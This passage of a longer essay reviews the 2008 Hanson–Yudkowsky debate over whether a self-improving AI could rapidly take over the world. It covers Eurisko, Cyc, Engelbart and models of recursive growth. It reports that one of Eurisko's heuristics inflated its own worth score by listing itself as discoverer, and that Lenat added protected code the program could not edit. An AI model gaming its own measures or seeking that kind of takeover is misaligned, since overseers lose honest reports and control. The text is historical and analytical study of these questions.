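Hanson suggested three reasons for the trend. One is that fewer generations now fit into a doubling time. At 25 years per generation, the hunting population took 10,000 generations to double and the farming population took 36, while the industrial economy doubles in less than one. A lead that lasts one doubling time therefore gives the leader's descendants less opportunity to displace everyone else.

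Another reason is that people can share information, so a better plow can spread by neighbors copying it. When competitors cannot learn from each other, as was the case between species, a better design spreads only if its owners replace the rest. Finally, economies have become more dependent on each other. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, because Western Europe industrialized as a unit.

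Hanson admitted that the first reason depends on the length of a generation, and an AI that can copy itself in an hour would have many generations in a week. He considered the other two trends robust and expected only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". A reader of the post objected that farming and industrial methods are hard to hide, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. If so, AI could reverse the trend toward easier copying.

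### UberTool and the gap between competitors

In the debate's opening post, on 12 November, Hanson put the same question to an investor. Some tools help people improve other tools, sometimes in a loop where A improves B, B improves C and C improves A. Hanson called a burst of such progress a storm. He thought storms usually ended quickly, and that no more than three in history had much changed the world's growth rate.

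Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool, that has found a promising set of tools. It keeps its main improvements secret and uses them to keep improving its tools, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of success would make UberTool worth funding, so Hanson asked what could convince an investor that it had that chance. Yudkowsky answered that it would need an innovation as important as animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming set too low a standard. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs should be more believable than UberTool, especially as the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar without taking over anything.

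On 16 November Hanson broke the question down into factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. He had in mind firms designing the next lawnmower or cell phone. The gap tends to widen when:

- competitors have unequal resources, or earlier wins help them win again
- someone can cheaply seize a valuable resource and then defend it
- competitors work for a long time before anyone compares the results
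- quality depends on a few crucial choices, which Hanson called *lumpy design*
- laws prevent competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs.

It tends to narrow when:

- firms need inputs from each other, so that the winner's suppliers gain too
- information leaks and rivals copy the best work
- competitors share standards, which helps them use what leaks
- governments or other groups stop anyone from winning too much
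- firms own shares in each other, or have the same values
- each competitor can survive in a different niche.

Hanson also listed the sensitivity of demand to quality and the tendency of users to choose whatever others use. With more competitors, the best is further above the average but closer to the second best.

Lumpy design matters most for the rest of the debate. If a product's score out of 100 depends on one choice that each firm has an even chance of getting right, half the firms score 100 and half score zero. If the score depends instead on a hundred separate such choices worth one point each, nearly every firm scores between 40 and 60.

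Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on all the factors on this list, but they disagreed about how AI would score on them. Yudkowsky added several factors, including differences in how competitors are designed and *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought recursivity and the advantage from earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would gain more from earlier wins than human teams with good tools would.

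### Content against architecture

By December the debate about lumpy design had turned to architecture (a mind's basic design) and content (its many separable pieces of knowledge and skill). Yudkowsky had argued that AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins", on 6 December, that new technologies usually settle on common standards, and that competitors then offer small variations on them. His examples of early forms that lost out include steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes.

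Hanson thought the designs at AI conferences were incompatible because academics cared more about writing papers than about making real systems. Commercial programmers tried much harder to follow standards and share sources. He expected groups that shared improvements to beat loners who started from scratch.

Hanson also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture would produce human-level intelligence. He argued that cells, ecosystems and rich economies all need a lot of good content as well as good structure, which was why he admired Cyc, a large database of common-sense facts. Yudkowsky asked if a human baby didn't learn from raw data. Hanson replied that the baby inherits a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then direct its attention and tell it things. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI needs some built-in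 assumptions, but he thought it could start with far fewer and learn the rest. Hanson still thought the AI would have to inherit large parts of what humans know.

On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights. A well-designed AI would need only a small group of programmers to teach it, and later a huge pool of electronic data. Both men could therefore accept an AI that learned from human writing. They disagreed about whether one project could collect and use what it needed or would depend on a whole industry's accumulated work.

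### Twenty insights

In "Wrapping Up" Hanson reduced the dispute to two questions: how powerful is architecture, and how quickly can people find new architectural insights? He imagined a series of twenty insights. Each makes an AI twice as effective, which is just enough to let the project find the next one. Together they multiply the AI's power by

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

or about a million. Hanson thought this was nowhere near enough. Of the more than twenty orders of magnitude that he thought an AI would need to take over the world, twenty doublings provide only six. To provide all twenty, each insight would have to make the AI ten times as effective. Otherwise the project would need about 66 insights that each doubled its power.

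However, if nanotechnology is two to six orders of magnitude past the critical point, as Yudkowsky estimated, Hanson's twenty insights would be just enough to reach it. The calculation therefore weakens Yudkowsky's case only if nanotechnology would be much harder to reach, or would give the AI much less power, than he supposed.

The insights would also have to come close together. If each had a hypothetical 90% chance of leading promptly to the next, a project would have only about a 12% chance of completing twenty such steps without a delay. Rivals could use any delay to catch up.

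Hanson asked what evidence there was for "a dense sequence of powerful architectural AI insights", and whether natural selection had ever produced one. He had not seen one in AI research, where he saw endless variations on a few old ideas, and systems that lacked content because academics had little reason to supply it.

Yudkowsky answered by pointing to the brain's visible flaws. He thought scientists spend so much mental effort on false leads and silly ideas that correcting this alone could speed up their thinking at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He accepted that evolution had probably left room for much better architectures, but he could not infer from this how much architecture contributes compared with content, or how easily anyone could find a long series of improvements.

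Under another post, Hanson said that some systems are just a mass of details that people have to master one by one. Yudkowsky wanted to ask separately whether compact insights into intelligence exist and whether some group could find them in a reasonable time. This distinction helps in reading the evidence, because even a very powerful insight would not produce Hanson's dense sequence of insights if the next one took thirty years to find.

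In February 2010 Hanson restated his view in *Is The City-ularity Near?* He cited an estimate that the land around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because people want to be near the other people there. Nobody fully understands how the city's organization creates this value. Hanson imagined geniuses discovering a deep theory of cities, designing a vastly better one and using the profits to conquer the world. He thought people do not worry about this because a good city depends on getting many details right, and a new design is risky because each change affects many other parts. He expected minds to improve gradually for the same reasons.

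A programmer can test a thousand versions of a program and delete the failures, which nobody can do with New York. This weakens the comparison between cities and software. Hanson allowed that starting from scratch might make changes easier to make, but he thought the designer would still have to know which changes were good.

### Which ideas may one use?

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to predict such things. They called the general ideas they reasoned with *abstractions*, because each covers some features of the world and leaves out the rest. Hanson gave the example of a hammer, whose weight and volume matter to someone packing a tool kit, while its color and texture matter to someone hanging it on a wall. He wanted to know which features had proved useful for predicting growth.

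As early as June 2008, Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's abstractions against history. If changes to the optimizing process itself matter most, he reasoned, then growth should have sped up most with the arrival of natural selection and human culture, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. He compared this ranking with five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of the five fitted the second group, and none fitted the first. The arrival of humans, farming and industry had changed growth rates by similar amounts, and Hanson did not believe that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers.

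Yudkowsky said Hanson had read too much into his theory. Yudkowsky was trying to measure how fast a process finds better designs, which may not show up in population or output. For example, a new kind of wolf might use 10% more energy to hunt 20% better. It would replace the old wolves, but if the supply of prey were fixed, there would be fewer wolves. Yudkowsky also allowed that an ordinary invention could have huge effects by making many others possible. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky could not connect the theory to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect it to.

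Hanson turned this complaint into a rule in "Test Near, Apply Far", on 3 December. An astronomer who invents a new kind of matter to explain the vast empty regions of distant space should look for it where it might turn up nearby before relying on that explanation. Theories are very easy to invent, and people can catch mistakes only where they already know a lot, so for a distant subject such as machine intelligence, Hanson would use only ideas that had already worked on familiar ones. He chose the economics of growth because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing its ideas on growing systems.

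In reply, Yudkowsky asked how someone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that observers at that time might not have had enough evidence to predict them decently. The concession matters because it means Hanson's rule can fail in the kind of case that Yudkowsky thought most resembled AI. But it does not show that any other method would have worked better.

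Yudkowsky also doubted that growth economics had been tested on the right subject. For example, computing power had doubled regularly, but only while human engineers did the work. He preferred a loose conclusion based on understanding the causes, such as "things should speed up here", to a precise trend that ignored them. He thought that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in a single category almost settled the argument in advance.

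Yudkowsky then asked whether Hanson followed his own rule. Yudkowsky had made a simple model of uploaded researchers who run on the computers they design, in which progress becomes faster and faster. He compared it with the model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, in which computers first raise human wages by doing a few jobs well and may eventually lower them by taking over most jobs. Both models described a world that nobody had observed, and Yudkowsky thought past experience supported his at least as well. Hanson answered that growth specialists were the best judges of such models, and Yudkowsky replied that all their experience was with humans.

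Yudkowsky discussed method in "Underconstrained Abstractions" and in a sequel on 9 December, where he asked what else one could do when no idea was easy to check against available data. He suggested imagining several possible outcomes and preferring arguments that still make sense when shortened to fit on a T-shirt, because they don't need every detail to be right. He also asked himself how indignant he would be if events did not follow his argument. These habits can expose a weak argument, but they depend on the judgment of the person using them, and Hanson wanted an outside check on that judgment.

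Hanson answered the charge that economists treat minds as black boxes by arguing that every usable model leaves out most of the world, and that what matters is which omissions do harm. He said economists already had models in which products improve, and an AI's hardware and software could be treated as products that people buy and sell. He and Yudkowsky would still have to find out how easily people or AIs can improve those parts, and how much smarter each improvement makes the whole mind.

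### The signs side by side

The table below lists signs from both men's posts, including some they gave only as descriptions of what they expected. "Before" means people could observe the sign before AI can improve itself quickly. An entry for Hanson may be something he predicted or something Yudkowsky ruled out.

| Observation | Whom it favors | When people could see it |
|---|---|---|
| A few insights into AI design each bring large gains and come close together | Yudkowsky | Before |
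| Most progress comes from many small improvements and accumulated content | Hanson | Before |
| Developers adopt common standards and trade content between systems | Hanson | Before |
| Each AI has to learn nearly everything for itself, because differently designed AIs cannot exchange what they know | Yudkowsky | Before |
| Information leaks and rivals soon match the leading project | Hanson | Before, and more telling during |
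| AIs match people at open-ended research in one field but cannot learn other jobs | Hanson | Before |
| Programmers push AI smoothly up to average human ability | Hanson, weakly | Before |
| A large addition of hardware makes a slowly self-improving AI improve very quickly | Yudkowsky | Only as a takeoff begins |
| AIs do original AI theory and no takeoff follows | Hanson | Only once AIs can do such work |
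| AI rises smoothly well past human level without understanding its own design | Hanson | Only once AI is past human level |
| A self-modifying AI improves itself to the level of a very smart human and then stops | Hanson | Only during |
| World output comes to double every week to every month, and many firms share the gains | Hanson | Only during |
| One AI goes from weak to able to take over the world within weeks, mostly through its own work | Yudkowsky | Only during |

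## What Eurisko, Engelbart and Cyc were taken to show

Yudkowsky and Hanson both looked for clues in earlier attempts to build something that improves itself. In a comment printed in their e-book, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI that puts much of its output into improving itself would follow a curve that is "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)". His reasons came partly from asking why a program called Eurisko stalled and why running a compiler on its own code doesn't produce faster and faster software. Hanson pointed to Douglas Engelbart's team of toolmakers and to Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge. None of these projects took off, and the two men disagreed about why.

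### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates a program from the language its author used into instructions for a processor. An optimizing compiler also makes the translated program run faster. Since a compiler is a program, someone could run it on its own code, then run the resulting faster compiler on the same code, and so on.

Yudkowsky explained on 25 November 2008 why an optimizing compiler cannot keep improving itself by compiling its own code. The compiler can make a program faster but must not change what the program does. The faster compiler therefore produces the same output as the original, and the process stops after one round.

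He then allowed for an exception. If the compiler has too little time to try every possible speedup, a faster version can try more of them. Suppose the first round makes it 20% faster, and extra searching finds extra speedups in proportion. Then

next total gain = 0.2 × (1 + current total gain)

The total gain rises from 20% to 24% to 24.8%, approaching 25%. Each addition is a fifth of the one before, so *k*, the amount of further improvement each improvement leads to, is 0.2. If *k* were 0.9, the compiler would level off at ten times its original speed. It would speed up without limit only if *k* were 1 or more.

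A reader of the post gave the real example of Microsoft's compilers, which could record how a program behaved in use and optimize it again with that data. The speedups were modest. This shows that a program can work on itself without taking off, but it is weak evidence about AI because a compiler cannot replace its own methods with better ones.

### Eurisko's editable rules

Eurisko could replace some of its own methods, and Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 as the successor to AM, the Automated Mathematician. AM started with basic ideas about sets and searched for interesting mathematical concepts using 243 *heuristics*, rules of thumb for choosing what to work on, what to try and what to keep.

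*Discovery Systems* (Haase 1987) describes how AM reached prime numbers. When some, but not all, examples of one concept were also examples of another, one of AM's heuristics made the overlap a new concept. Some factorizations of numbers consist of exactly two factors, so AM defined that set and examined which numbers belonged to it, which led to the primes. AM then restricted addition to primes and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

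AM's progress later slowed, and Lenat thought it needed new heuristics for the new subjects it had reached. The obvious solution was to let the heuristics work on each other. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that this almost always produced useless rules, and that he needed years to understand why.

AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program. To generalize "set of sets", it could replace "set" with "list" throughout the program and get "list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. Small changes to short Lisp programs often produce useful mathematics because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. A heuristic, however, had an IF part and a THEN part. Many of these parts were longer than a page of code, and a blind change to that much code usually breaks it.

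Lenat solved this by storing each heuristic as a *unit*, a record with dozens of labeled *slots*. One slot might hold a quick test of whether the heuristic could be relevant, another a slower and more careful test, and another the instructions for creating new concepts. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. The same kinds of small changes then began to produce valid heuristics. Eurisko also created new types of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

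Since a heuristic was a unit like any other, one heuristic could modify another. In Lenat's example, one rule was to generalize anything that had often worked, and Eurisko applied it to a heuristic called H12. Another heuristic then replaced the AND between H12's conditions with OR. The new version passed its quick test for relevance much more often, but it wasn't useful more often. Eurisko deleted it and generated several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent after a trial period.

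Eurisko had the kind of feedback that Yudkowsky called recursion, and he considered the program more recursive, in an important sense, than humans or natural selection. Lenat had also made its main control loop editable, hoping that Eurisko would improve it, but the program's changes to the loop always caused bugs. Lenat blamed its poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. So although Eurisko had access to its own design, it was nowhere near Yudkowsky's milestone of an AI that can do AI theory.

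Editable rules also led to a kind of cheating. One new heuristic quickly reached a worth of 999, on a scale that ended at 1,000, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Eurisko could also have edited any safeguard Lenat wrote, so he finally added what Yudkowsky calls a protected level, a small core of code that the rest of the program could not change.

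Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, treat this episode as an early case of a general difficulty. A system that invents new concepts also needs new ways to judge them, and a heuristic that can influence the judging can raise its score without doing better work. Neither man discussed this problem much in 2008, but it is a plausible reason for self-improvement to stall, because an AI with a faulty measure of progress can keep changing itself without getting better at anything except scoring well on that measure.

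### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in *Traveller*, a science-fiction game whose players design fleets of spaceships. In the tournament version, each player had a budget of a trillion credits, and the rules filled more than a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, which gives around 10⁵⁰ possible designs, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships.

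Lenat added 146 units to Eurisko by hand to describe the game. He gave it a reasonable starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge weapon. Eurisko then simulated battles between variants of the fleet, compared the winner with the loser, and proposed general design rules that would explain the result. If several rules fitted, it designed fleets that followed one rule and broke another, and simulated battles between them. At first it changed the designs at random, but later it used the rules it had found to guide the changes. The work took 1,300 hours of computing time.

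Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small missile weapons. Most other entrants brought about twenty large ships. In a typical first exchange of fire, the opponent sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships and lost 5. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and Eurisko had 46. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organizers then changed the rules to remove the weaknesses Eurisko had exploited. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmored ships.

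The second win is better evidence of self-improvement than the first, because a discovery from the first round of work made the second easier. Many of the 1981 designs were illegal or useless in 1982, but most of the general heuristics that Eurisko had found about the game still worked. One was to make nearly extreme choices, and Eurisko used it in 1982 to design a ship with almost no defenses that had a key role in the new fleet.

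Lenat divided the credit for the victory "about 60/40%" between himself and Eurisko, with the larger share for himself, and added that neither could have won alone. Each morning, after the program had run all night, he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognized the value of some of them and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, agree with the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 assessment that Eurisko's practical success depended heavily on its user to judge the output and prune bad heuristics.

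The game also suited Eurisko unusually well. Each simulated battle produced a clear result in two to thirty minutes, and human players had explored few of the possible designs. Lenat wrote that the program had mostly found loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Such discoveries could win tournaments, but Lenat expected few of them to apply to real ships. Nor would they have helped Eurisko get better at improving itself.

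### Why Eurisko stalled

Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko eventually ran out of steam and that Lenat could not push it further. Lenat's 1983 paper does not describe this ending. He submitted it in August 1982, when he was looking forward to the next tournament and planned to concentrate on computer chip design. It does report earlier signs of trouble. In 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. Eurisko worked on chip design roughly ten times as long as on Traveller, and about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

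Yudkowsky blamed Eurisko's failure to keep improving on the way it searched. Its changes to itself were either blind, like mutations, or produced by simple rules, so it explored the possibilities very slowly. It lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. In his terms, *k*, the average number of new improvements that each improvement led to, stayed below 1. One reader asked if he had any evidence that insight applies to the creation of intelligence at all. This was the right question, because Eurisko's failure without insight does not show that a program with insight would have kept improving.

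Lenat had come to see the choice of representation as decisive. AM did well as long as useful concepts took a couple of lines of Lisp, and slowed down when they grew to half a page. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown also stressed that representation is crucial to forming theories. Cao and Yang conclude, more harshly, that much of AM's apparent creativity was an accident of its encoding. AM had seemed to expand mathematics on its own, but John McCarthy had unknowingly contributed through his design of Lisp.

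Haase found another cause when he partly rebuilt both programs at MIT in the 1980s. He argued that discovery continues only if a program can use its new concepts to find more. One of AM's heuristics converted any list into a standard list of the same length, made up of identical tokens. Lenat recognized these standard lists as numbers, and they took AM from set theory into arithmetic. But the heuristic could detect only a few kinds of pattern, and nothing it produced contained any of them, so AM used it only once. Haase's program, Cyrano, replaced it with a version intended to work on its own results.

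These explanations are compatible, since insight, a suitable representation and reusable concepts would each raise the share of useful changes, and so raise *k*. But they lead to different expectations about what comes next. If Eurisko mainly lacked a general understanding of its own design, as Yudkowsky believed, then an AI with that understanding might remove all the other obstacles by itself. If every new subject needs its own representation, and people have to work most of them out slowly, progress will look more like Hanson's accumulation of details. The evidence is mixed, because Lenat spent six years on the representation of heuristics, but Eurisko added some new types of slot without him.

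None of these diagnoses was properly tested. Lenat admitted that his was circular, since he had derived his criteria for a suitable subject from the same successes and failures he used them to explain. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure for AI because nobody had run follow-up experiments to establish why it worked and why it stopped. This is somewhat unfair to Lenat and Haase, who both tried to find out, but very few people could check their answers because Lenat did not release Eurisko's code. Someone in the LessWrong discussion *lets reimplement eurisko* searched for later work on the program and found essentially none.

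Eurisko's code has since turned up. According to White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a remark in Lenat's thesis about where he kept AM's files prompted a search for their names in November 2023. The search led to a public archive of Stanford's old computer system, where Lenat's files had been password-protected until his death earlier that year. The files include AM, Eurisko and material for Traveller. Another programmer has since run Eurisko on a modern revival of its original Lisp system "with almost no changes". Running the program does not by itself reproduce its wins, but researchers could now measure how far it gets without Lenat's nightly corrections.

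### Cyc and the lesson Lenat drew

Lenat started his next project, Cyc, in 1984. He and his staff wrote common-sense knowledge by hand, one statement at a time, in a logical language that a computer could reason with. They wanted to give Cyc enough knowledge to ask good questions, read, and eventually learn for itself. Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat had been "wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had praised Eurisko and then ignored what Lenat had learned from it.

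According to Hanson's "I Heart Cyc" (1 December 2008), the lesson was that people overrate architecture and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. On this view, researchers should stop starting from scratch and combine their work in one large store of knowledge. Hanson quoted a 1993 article in which Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha called content the bottleneck and mocked "empty AIR", short for architecture, implementation and representation. If they were right, an AI would be less likely to take off by redesigning its own architecture.

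Lenat held this view by 1993, but his 1983 paper supports it only in part. There he wrote that an appropriate representation mattered even more than discovering new heuristics, and representation is the R in the AIR that he later dismissed. He also counted Eurisko's lack of common sense as an advantage in Traveller, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looks like. Someone who knew only Eurisko's published results could reasonably have concluded that AI needed better architecture. Hanson's appeal to Lenat's judgment therefore depends on trusting the experience behind it more than the published experiments.

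Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed a test in which someone replaces every English word in an AI with a meaningless symbol and sees what the AI can still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might count and check simple sets of axioms, but he thought the rest of its apparent knowledge existed only in the minds of people who read the English labels. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc in its current form even if a million programmers worked on it with a computer the size of the moon.

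Hanson answered that the test was unfair. If someone replaced every word Yudkowsky spoke or heard with a random symbol, he could not hold a conversation either, but this would not prove that he knew nothing. Hanson also thought that answering encyclopedia questions might be a good ability to develop first. His criticism of the test seems correct, because much of what people know consists of connections between words. Yudkowsky's stronger point was that Cyc lacked abilities such as reasoning with probabilities, making decisions, sensing and acting.

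In his post, Hanson also predicted that if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats, because no other source came close to it in size and scope. This did not happen on any important scale. Lenat kept working on Cyc at his company Cycorp until he died in August 2023, and Cycorp used it in commercial products, but Cyc never learned to read well enough to teach itself. The leading AI systems of 2026 got their knowledge from enormous collections of text and other data.

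Cyc's fate counts against writing knowledge by hand, as Yudkowsky said it would. It is weaker evidence against the claim that AI needs a great deal of content, since the systems that overtook Cyc absorbed far more content than Cyc ever held. Hanson was also cautious about timing, noting that Cyc still contained only a small fraction of common-sense knowledge and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

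### Engelbart's tool builders

Hanson's favorite precedent was Douglas Engelbart, whom he named as the person who had come closest to the plan of UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company with ever-improving tools. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team could use computers to build better tools for its own work, then use those tools to build better ones. His team went on to develop the mouse, a working hypertext system and an early form of video conferencing, which he demonstrated to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco in 1968.

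Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that the team's tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. He doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from traveling forward in time to see modern software. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

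Yudkowsky found the comparison between a mouse and a self-improving AI flabbergasting. He guessed that a computer gave its user perhaps a 10% advantage on various kinds of problem. People still had to do most of the work of improving computers, and "the mouse doesn't run off and write better mice", so *k* was below 1. He also thought that Engelbart could not have kept most of the gains, because anyone could copy what the team had learned. He would have seen the case differently if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point. He titled his follow-up post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive".

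Hanson questioned the 10% figure, especially for making better computer tools. He also asked why Yudkowsky called only changes to mental architecture recursive, when many inventions had widened the range of things people could change. Yudkowsky explained that he cared about improvements people could use to make still better tools, and was not counting tasks such as difficult integrals, where a computer obviously helps far more. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

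As a reader's comment brought out, the issue is whether one gain leads to another, not really how large the gain is. If all the workers in an office had to spend their time on better tools, a gain of 10% might be enough, because each round would start from a higher level. With Engelbart's tools, one gain often did not lead to another, because programmers had to think of the next idea themselves and a mouse helped little with that.

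Engelbart's story fits Hanson's expectations well. The ideas leaked out, other people improved them, and the whole computer industry benefited rather than the team that started first. But Yudkowsky would have predicted the same outcome for tools that left their users' brains unchanged. Engelbart's team also lost its funding, which makes it a poor test of how far a well-funded team could get. As Hanson acknowledged, Engelbart had never suggested that his team might take over the world.

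### Cells, farming and industry

In his June 2008 post "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory on the history of life and of human economies and found that changes to the optimizing process did not match the jumps in growth well. He offered other explanations for the two jumps he knew best, both of which involve growing scale instead of a new way of thinking. Farming probably began once people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He guessed that industry needed networks of science-like specialists, which became possible only when the economy was large and dense enough.

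He also concluded that being able to change its own design does not give an AI the wisdom to make useful changes, so gaining that ability might not be a dramatic event. Eurisko supports this conclusion, since it had full access to its control code and only ever damaged it.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had overinterpreted him, but his own June post gave grounds for this reading. He wrote there that when a change such as sex or science reaches the optimizing process, history enters a new epoch and "everything proceeds faster from there". If he meant the rate at which better designs appear, Hanson had measured the wrong thing, but nobody has a historical record of that rate. Hanson said in November that economists pay close attention to which changes raise growth rates, and he wanted to see how Yudkowsky's distinction compared with theirs.

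His test therefore casts doubt on the rule that deeper changes always bring faster growth. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction about AI, because the brain's design stayed nearly the same through both farming and industry, and Yudkowsky was predicting what happens when that kind of design starts to change.

### Learning from projects that stalled

Yudkowsky's theory predicts a flat curve for every system below the threshold, and Hanson also expected small projects to fall short. If each view made Eurisko's failure about 95% likely, the failure does not change their relative odds. The same applies to Engelbart's team and the compiler.

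Even if a skeptic rejects the idea of a threshold and counts these projects as ordinary failed attempts at a takeoff, there are too few of them to justify much confidence that the next attempt would fail. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures and no successes. That is one in seven after five failures, and it takes 98 failures to reach 1%. Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by a single AI below 1%, so he needed more evidence than these projects. He found it in the many past bursts of tool improvement that had faded without changing the world's growth rate.

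Failures can help locate a threshold if someone measures how far each one fell short. Fermi could predict which layer would make his reactor critical because he had first measured neutrons in a series of smaller piles, none of which could sustain a reaction. Nobody made comparable measurements of Eurisko. Lenat counted eleven heuristics that it found in mathematics, but he did not report whether they helped it find more heuristics faster. A researcher could test this with the recovered code by running Eurisko overnight without intervention, once with its own discoveries and once without them, and comparing the results.

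## Whether each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier

Eurisko and the other projects stalled too early to show what happens when a system keeps improving itself. Each improvement makes such a system better at finding the next one, but the remaining improvements may also be harder to find. Yudkowsky thought that above some threshold the system's growing ability would easily outweigh the growing difficulty. Hanson saw no good reason to assume this. Neither man had measurements that could settle the question in 2008, and researchers have since tried to produce some.

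### Bonds and chip designers

Yudkowsky explained the mathematics of feedback in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post of 5 December 2008, with the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest too. Income has risen to $100,500 a year, but it rises only once, so the graph of total earnings is still a straight line. If *m* is the yearly income, total earnings after *t* years are

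y = mt

If the friend reinvests the interest, new income depends on how much money there already is:

dy/dt = my

The solution is exponential growth, y = y₀e^(mt), where y₀ is the starting amount. In Yudkowsky's example, the friend holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest. The money grows by 4% a year and reaches about $711,000 after fifty years. If the friend had spent all the interest, the bonds would still be worth $100,000.

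Yudkowsky suggested telling the two cases apart by giving the friend an unexpected $10,000. The windfall raises future income if the friend habitually invests half of any money that comes in, but makes no lasting difference if the friend buys one small bond a year regardless.

He applied the same test to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months. Some people thought the law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018, the doubling time would change by only about a month. A reader objected that engineers could not simulate modern chips on the 1998 machines. Yudkowsky thought they could use clusters of them, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem.

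He then imagined that the engineers were brain emulations running on the chips they designed. Let *s* be the speed of computers and *y* the total time the engineers have experienced. With human engineers, who experience time at a constant rate, Moore's law says that s = e^t in suitable units. Yudkowsky assumed that progress really depends on the engineers' own time, so that s = e^y. But emulated engineers experience time at the speed of their chips, which gives

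dy/dt = e^y

Dividing both sides by e^y and integrating gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where *C* is a constant, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t)

The speed of the computers at time *t* is 1/(*C* − *t*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches *C*. In a simpler version, the first doubling takes eighteen months, the second takes nine because the engineers now think twice as fast, and the third takes four and a half. The infinite series of doublings takes thirty-six months in total. If the engineers moved to better chips continuously instead of after each doubling, the total would be about twenty-six months.

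Yudkowsky said the model, in which emulated engineers design the chips they run on, was "not the tiniest bit realistic". The engineers eventually reach infinite speed, which physics does not allow. They also become faster but not smarter, which he thought left out the most interesting part. Still, he thought the model showed how feedback changes a growth curve. Giving the engineers chips from six doublings ahead would multiply their rate of progress by 64. If they ran at a hundred times human speed, an obstacle that took them ten years of their own time to overcome would delay the outside world by only about five weeks.

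This last result depends on Yudkowsky's assumption that the engineers' robotic hands and sensors sped up along with their thoughts. Any step that stayed slow, such as building a chip factory, would hold them back. Hanson objected more generally that the model was "extremely stark" and left out the usual elements of even the simplest growth models. He had also pointed out that causes can encourage one another in a loop without producing accelerating growth. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off, and that a system whose output stayed flat could remain stuck for a billion years.

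### The width of the keyhole

Yudkowsky summarized his prediction as "flatline or FOOM", meaning that self-improvement would either stall or accelerate sharply. He argued that growth at a human pace would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He compared this narrow range of outcomes to the range of livable temperatures, which seems normal to people because they live in it but is tiny next to the range between empty space and the inside of a star.

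Yudkowsky did not think equations could predict how a real takeoff would unfold, because feedback would magnify small irregularities. A reader therefore asked how he could rule out a six-month takeoff. He answered that predicting an asteroid's path is a different problem from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit Earth.

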